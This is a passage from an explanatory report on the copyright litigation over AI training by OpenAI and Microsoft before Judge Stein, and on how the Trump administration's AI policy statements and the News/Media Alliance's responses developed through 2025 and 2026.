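The next major test is before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who oversees the combined lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide fair use without a trial. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

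OpenAI bases its argument on harm on how little of the articles' text can be extracted. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* summarizes OpenAI's claim that extraction attempts produced partial copies of fewer than 2.6 percent of the works, averaging under 4.4 percent of each work copied. OpenAI compared this with the 16 percent that experts extracted in the Google Books case, where the Second Circuit found fair use. It added that two-thirds of the *Times* works at issue appeared before 1981, including sports results from 1941.

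These figures weaken a claim that ChatGPT substitutes for the articles it trained on, because few people would have paid to read the 1941 results. They have much less bearing on license fees, since a long archive is one of the things a newspaper can sell to a developer. The age of the works therefore makes the circularity question more important. If lost fees don't count, publishers may be able to show little other harm from training on much of the archive.

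The publishers answered in a 76-page brief on 23 October, arguing that neither training nor retrieval was fair use and that they had given no implied license (permission inferred from their conduct), according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). A week later the Alliance filed a supporting brief, joined by the National Newspaper Association, the National Press Photographers Association and the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. Editor and Publisher's *News/Media Alliance files amicus brief in news publisher suits against OpenAI* described the suits as covering both training and real-time answers. Local news groups and the NewsGuild union filed separately on the same day as the Alliance, arguing that unpaid use threatens community journalism, according to Rebuild Local News' *Local News Publishers, Unions and Advocacy Groups File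 Amicus Brief* (2026).

Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein allowed 56 such outside briefs on 6 November. In one, the talent agency CAA and the Human Consent Foundation did not advocate any outcome but argued that training licenses are workable, which supports the publishers against Sag's claim about scale.

No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Stein can disagree with the California judges and the Third Circuit, but he must follow the Second Circuit's decisions in *Texaco* and *Bill Graham Archives*. If he finds training transformative, the publishers will probably need proof of lost readers or subscribers, and their licensing deals will help them little. If he does not, those deals become some of their best evidence. He could also reach different answers on training and retrieval, or find that disputed facts require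 a trial.

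## What did the administration say later, and how did the Alliance react?

While judges considered these cases, the Trump administration went from saying nothing about training in its formal policy to backing the developers' view of the law. It proposed no fair-use exemption in the AI Action Plan or in the legislative framework that followed in March 2026, where it told Congress to leave the question to the courts. The Alliance's public responses were polite and selective.

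### A plan without copyright

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) does not contain the terms "copyright" or "fair use". "Intellectual property" appears once, in a passage about security risks to "American AI companies, talent, intellectual property, and systems". The passage concerns the AI companies' own property and recommends that the Defense Department and other agencies help developers guard against hackers and insiders. That would not address publishers' complaints about the developers.

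The developers did not get the affirmation of fair use they had asked for in March. Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* called this a "surprising snub" and suggested that Hollywood's lobbyists might have fought the AI industry to a draw. That is a guess, supported only by the entertainment lobby's total political spending in 2024, about $74.7 million. According to Publishers Weekly, administration officials told Politico that the courts should decide whether training is legal, which is a simpler reason to leave the subject alone.

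OpenAI did better on its request for more government-held data. In the plan, the White House recommended quality standards for scientific datasets used in training and secure ways for researchers to work with restricted federal data.

The Alliance had no more success with its requests than the developers had with theirs on fair use. It had asked for voluntary licensing, transparency and fair competition, but the plan recommends neither content licensing nor disclosure of training data. The plan also leans against the Alliance's request on competition, calling for a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, began under President Biden, to make sure they do not "unduly burden AI innovation".

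The Association of American Publishers, a separate trade body, welcomed the plan on the day of its release. According to Publishers Weekly, it stressed that the plan did not weaken copyright in the way some technology companies had wanted. Its president, Maria Pallante, said that good AI depends on good authorship, which makes copyright protection and licensing "even more essential". She issued the statement before Trump spoke that afternoon, so she was responding only to the plan.

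### "Not doable"

Trump launched the plan at a Washington summit hosted by the All-In podcast and the Hill and Valley Forum, a technology policy group. In apparently unscripted remarks, he said a successful AI program could not pay for "every single article, book or anything else" it learned from. He called paying "not doable", according to the transcript in IPI's *President Trump's Comments on Copyright & AI*.

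Trump began by comparing AI to a human reader, who gains knowledge from a book without breaking copyright law or making "deals with every content provider". OpenAI had made the same comparison in its March submission. Neither mentioned the copying that training involves.

Trump also argued that China was not paying, and that American companies had to "play by the same set of rules". He did not say how much having to pay would slow them down. Taken literally, his argument would let the competing country with the weakest copyright protection set the standard for everyone else.

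His remaining reason was that developers would have to negotiate "thousands" of contracts "for every time we use AI". This exaggerates the problem, because a developer would negotiate a training license before building the model, not each time someone used it.

Trump then set a limit, saying, "Of course, you can't copy or plagiarize an article". Clifford (2025) quoted this sentence in a short Bloomberg report, *Trump Says AI Should Be Able to Use Some Copyrighted Material*, and put the word "some" in the headline. Trump probably meant that a model should not reproduce articles in its answers. A literal ban on copying would also rule out training, and he went on to say that AI must be free to "use that pool of knowledge" without negotiating contracts.

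Complete Music Update's *Getting AI companies to agree to licensing deals with copyright owners* (2025) concluded that the president had accepted the technology sector's argument. He clearly had, but he announced no policy on it, and the officials who later spoke to Politico left the question to the courts.

Coffey and the Alliance do not appear to have answered the speech directly at the time, but News Corp chief Robert Thomson appeared to challenge Trump in August, according to Publishers Weekly's *News Corp Chief Robert Thomson Stands Up for Copyright* (2025). Thomson said that much is made of competition with China, but that America's advantage is its ingenuity and creativity. The Alliance had made a similar case to the White House in March.

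### The autumn letters

The AI Action Plan recommended asking businesses and the public which federal rules get in the way of AI. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025), the White House science office, published that request on 26 September and took comments until 27 October. It asked about statutes, regulations, guidance and administrative processes that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. The wording favored developers, who could present copyright law as one of the hindrances.

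The Alliance replied on the last day with its *Response to the Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025). According to MediaPost's *News/Media Alliance Urges New AI Development Regulation*, it argued that strong intellectual property rights, licensing and transparency requirements would speed up AI, and that weak enforcement of competition law was hurting both publishers and "Little Tech".

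It also named "uncertainty regarding copyright exceptions" as a hindrance to AI development. Developers could have made the same complaint, but they want certainty that training is free, which publishers oppose. The complaint is also somewhat at odds with the Alliance's trust in the courts, which were the main source of the uncertainty. The Alliance still defended them, writing that judges were "setting the 'smart rules' that will be needed for the next century".

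The phrase "smart rules" referred to a recent statement by Trump. The Alliance said it agreed with him that AI rules "have to be smart" and "more brilliant than even the technology itself". The transcript in Roll Call's *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025) shows that he said this in his 23 July speech. He was talking about AI regulation in general and had just warned against stopping the industry with "foolish rules". The Alliance used the remark to support court rulings on copyright, although Trump had opposed its position on copyright in the same speech by calling paying for articles not doable.

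In the letter, the Alliance asked for new rules on transparency but not on copyright, where it called existing law "capable and sufficient". MediaPost's headline, which describes the letter as a call for new regulation, is accurate only on transparency.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that Google helps fund, asked the administration to ensure that all AI training counts as fair use, according to Pedigo (2025), in *Chamber of Progress asks for blank check for big tech*. Pedigo lobbies for Digital Content Next, another publishers' association, so this is an opponent's account. He says the request covers every use of copyrighted material in training "no matter the circumstances". If that is accurate, the Chamber wanted to end the case-by-case weighing of the four fair-use factors, which no president can do alone.

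Pedigo argued that if the law were on the Chamber's side, it would not need the president's help. The same argument applies to publishers, who also say that existing law protects them and also lobby the White House. Pedigo overstated his side's record in court when he wrote that the judges in the two California book cases had ruled that AI models were "likely developed unlawfully". Both developers won on training, although Anthropic lost on its pirated library.

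His point that technology companies differ was better supported. Microsoft had reportedly told publishers, "You deserve to be paid on the quality of your IP." But a company can pay for good content and still maintain that it owes nothing for training. Microsoft also belonged to the coalition that asked the White House to affirm fair use, and it is a defendant in the New York litigation.

### The March 2026 framework

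The administration formally stated its position on training on 20 March 2026, in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a set of recommendations to Congress. In the section on intellectual property, the administration said it "believes that training of AI models on copyrighted material does not violate copyright laws". It acknowledged that there are arguments to the contrary and therefore supported letting the courts resolve the issue. It added that Congress should do nothing that would affect how the courts resolve it.

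ChatGPT Is Eating the World described this as an attempt to balance the interests of developers and publishers. Developers got the affirmation missing from the AI Action Plan, but it had no legal force, and publishers kept the right to sue and to prove market harm.

The advice to Congress discourages both the statute that some fair-use advocates had wanted and bills that would require consent. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced such a bill two days before Trump's July speech. Their AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would let creators sue companies that trained on their work without explicit permission, Publishers Weekly reported. Court rulings on fair use would matter much less if that bill became law.

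The administration said Congress should consider letting copyright owners bargain collectively with AI companies over licensing payments "without incurring antitrust liability". Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing on prices, so newspapers that bargain as a group risk breaking it. The administration added that such a law should not address "when or whether such licensing is required".

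Collective bargaining could help publishers even if they lose in court. A developer that can't agree on a price with one newspaper can usually get similar news from another, but not if hundreds of newspapers bargain together. The newspapers would need something to withhold, though, and free local news sites would mostly lack that if training is fair use.

The framework also says that creators and publishers should have protection from AI outputs that infringe their work. This is close to the limit Trump set when he ruled out plagiarism. An output rule would help a newspaper whose articles a chatbot repeats almost word for word, but it would not make the developer pay for training on them.

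The administration did not recommend that developers disclose their training data, but it did recommend that Congress stop states from regulating AI development. Such a ban would probably cover state laws requiring disclosure, so publishers could lose state law as a means of getting transparency, with no federal requirement to replace it.

Two days before the framework came out, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft called the "Trump America AI Act". The law firm Alston & Bird noted that the draft generally reflected the framework's priorities but differed notably from it on copyright.

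### Coffey's welcome

Coffey responded to the framework the same day in a News/Media Alliance statement. She thanked the White House and said the Alliance agreed with its "clear recognition" that intellectual property rights, "particularly those of publishers", must be respected. She added that "the devil is in the details" and that the Alliance would keep talking to the administration and congressional leaders.

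| Issue | The White House's position | Coffey's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether training is lawful | The administration believes it is | No mention |
| Who should decide | The courts, without interference from Congress | No mention |
| Collective licensing | Congress should consider allowing it | No mention |
| Publishers' rights | Protection from infringing outputs | Praise for recognizing these rights |
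| Disclosure of training data | No recommendation | A call for "transparency" |

Her praise has some basis in the text. The section's title refers to respecting intellectual property rights, and its opening sentence names publishers. But that sentence is about outputs, and in the next paragraph the administration says it believes that training on publishers' articles without permission is legal. Coffey's statement does not mention that the White House had just sided with the developers on the main legal question.

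She also left out two points that favored her members. The Alliance had argued for a year that the courts should decide, and the White House now agreed. Collective bargaining would help the small publishers the Alliance was organizing a collective license for. She may have wanted a short statement, or she may have avoided mentioning the courts because that would have raised the administration's view of how they should rule.

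Coffey's call for "strong, unambiguous guardrails" on transparency and accountability was in effect a criticism, since the intellectual property section contains no such guardrails for training data. She presented it as something to discuss further.

### Opposite sides in court

In September 2026, the Justice Department filed a brief in the New York litigation supporting fair use for training, and OpenAI has since cited it against the *Times*. The brief is compatible with the framework's position that the courts should decide the question, but it is less neutral than the framework's wording might suggest.

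The Alliance's October brief supported the publishers, Editor and Publisher reported, so the Alliance and the administration were now taking opposite positions on AI training before the same judge.

The Alliance's conciliatory tone therefore probably did not reflect agreement with the administration on the law. Its position on training was much the same in October 2026 as in March 2025. It did agree with the White House that judges should settle the question, and could sincerely welcome that. But it quoted Trump's line about smart rules and passed over the administration's view of training, apparently to keep a good relationship. Coffey did not say so in her statement on the framework, and this reading of her motives is an inference.

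The Alliance had practical reasons to be tactful. Its main legislative project by late 2026 was the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which would require web crawlers to identify themselves. The bill would ordinarily need Trump's signature. It also fits the framework's advice to Congress, because it would give publishers information about crawlers without deciding whether training is fair use.

The administration also had not proposed a change in copyright law that the Alliance could oppose. When Australia was considering such a change that October, the Alliance bluntly asked politicians there to reject it, Editor and Publisher reported.
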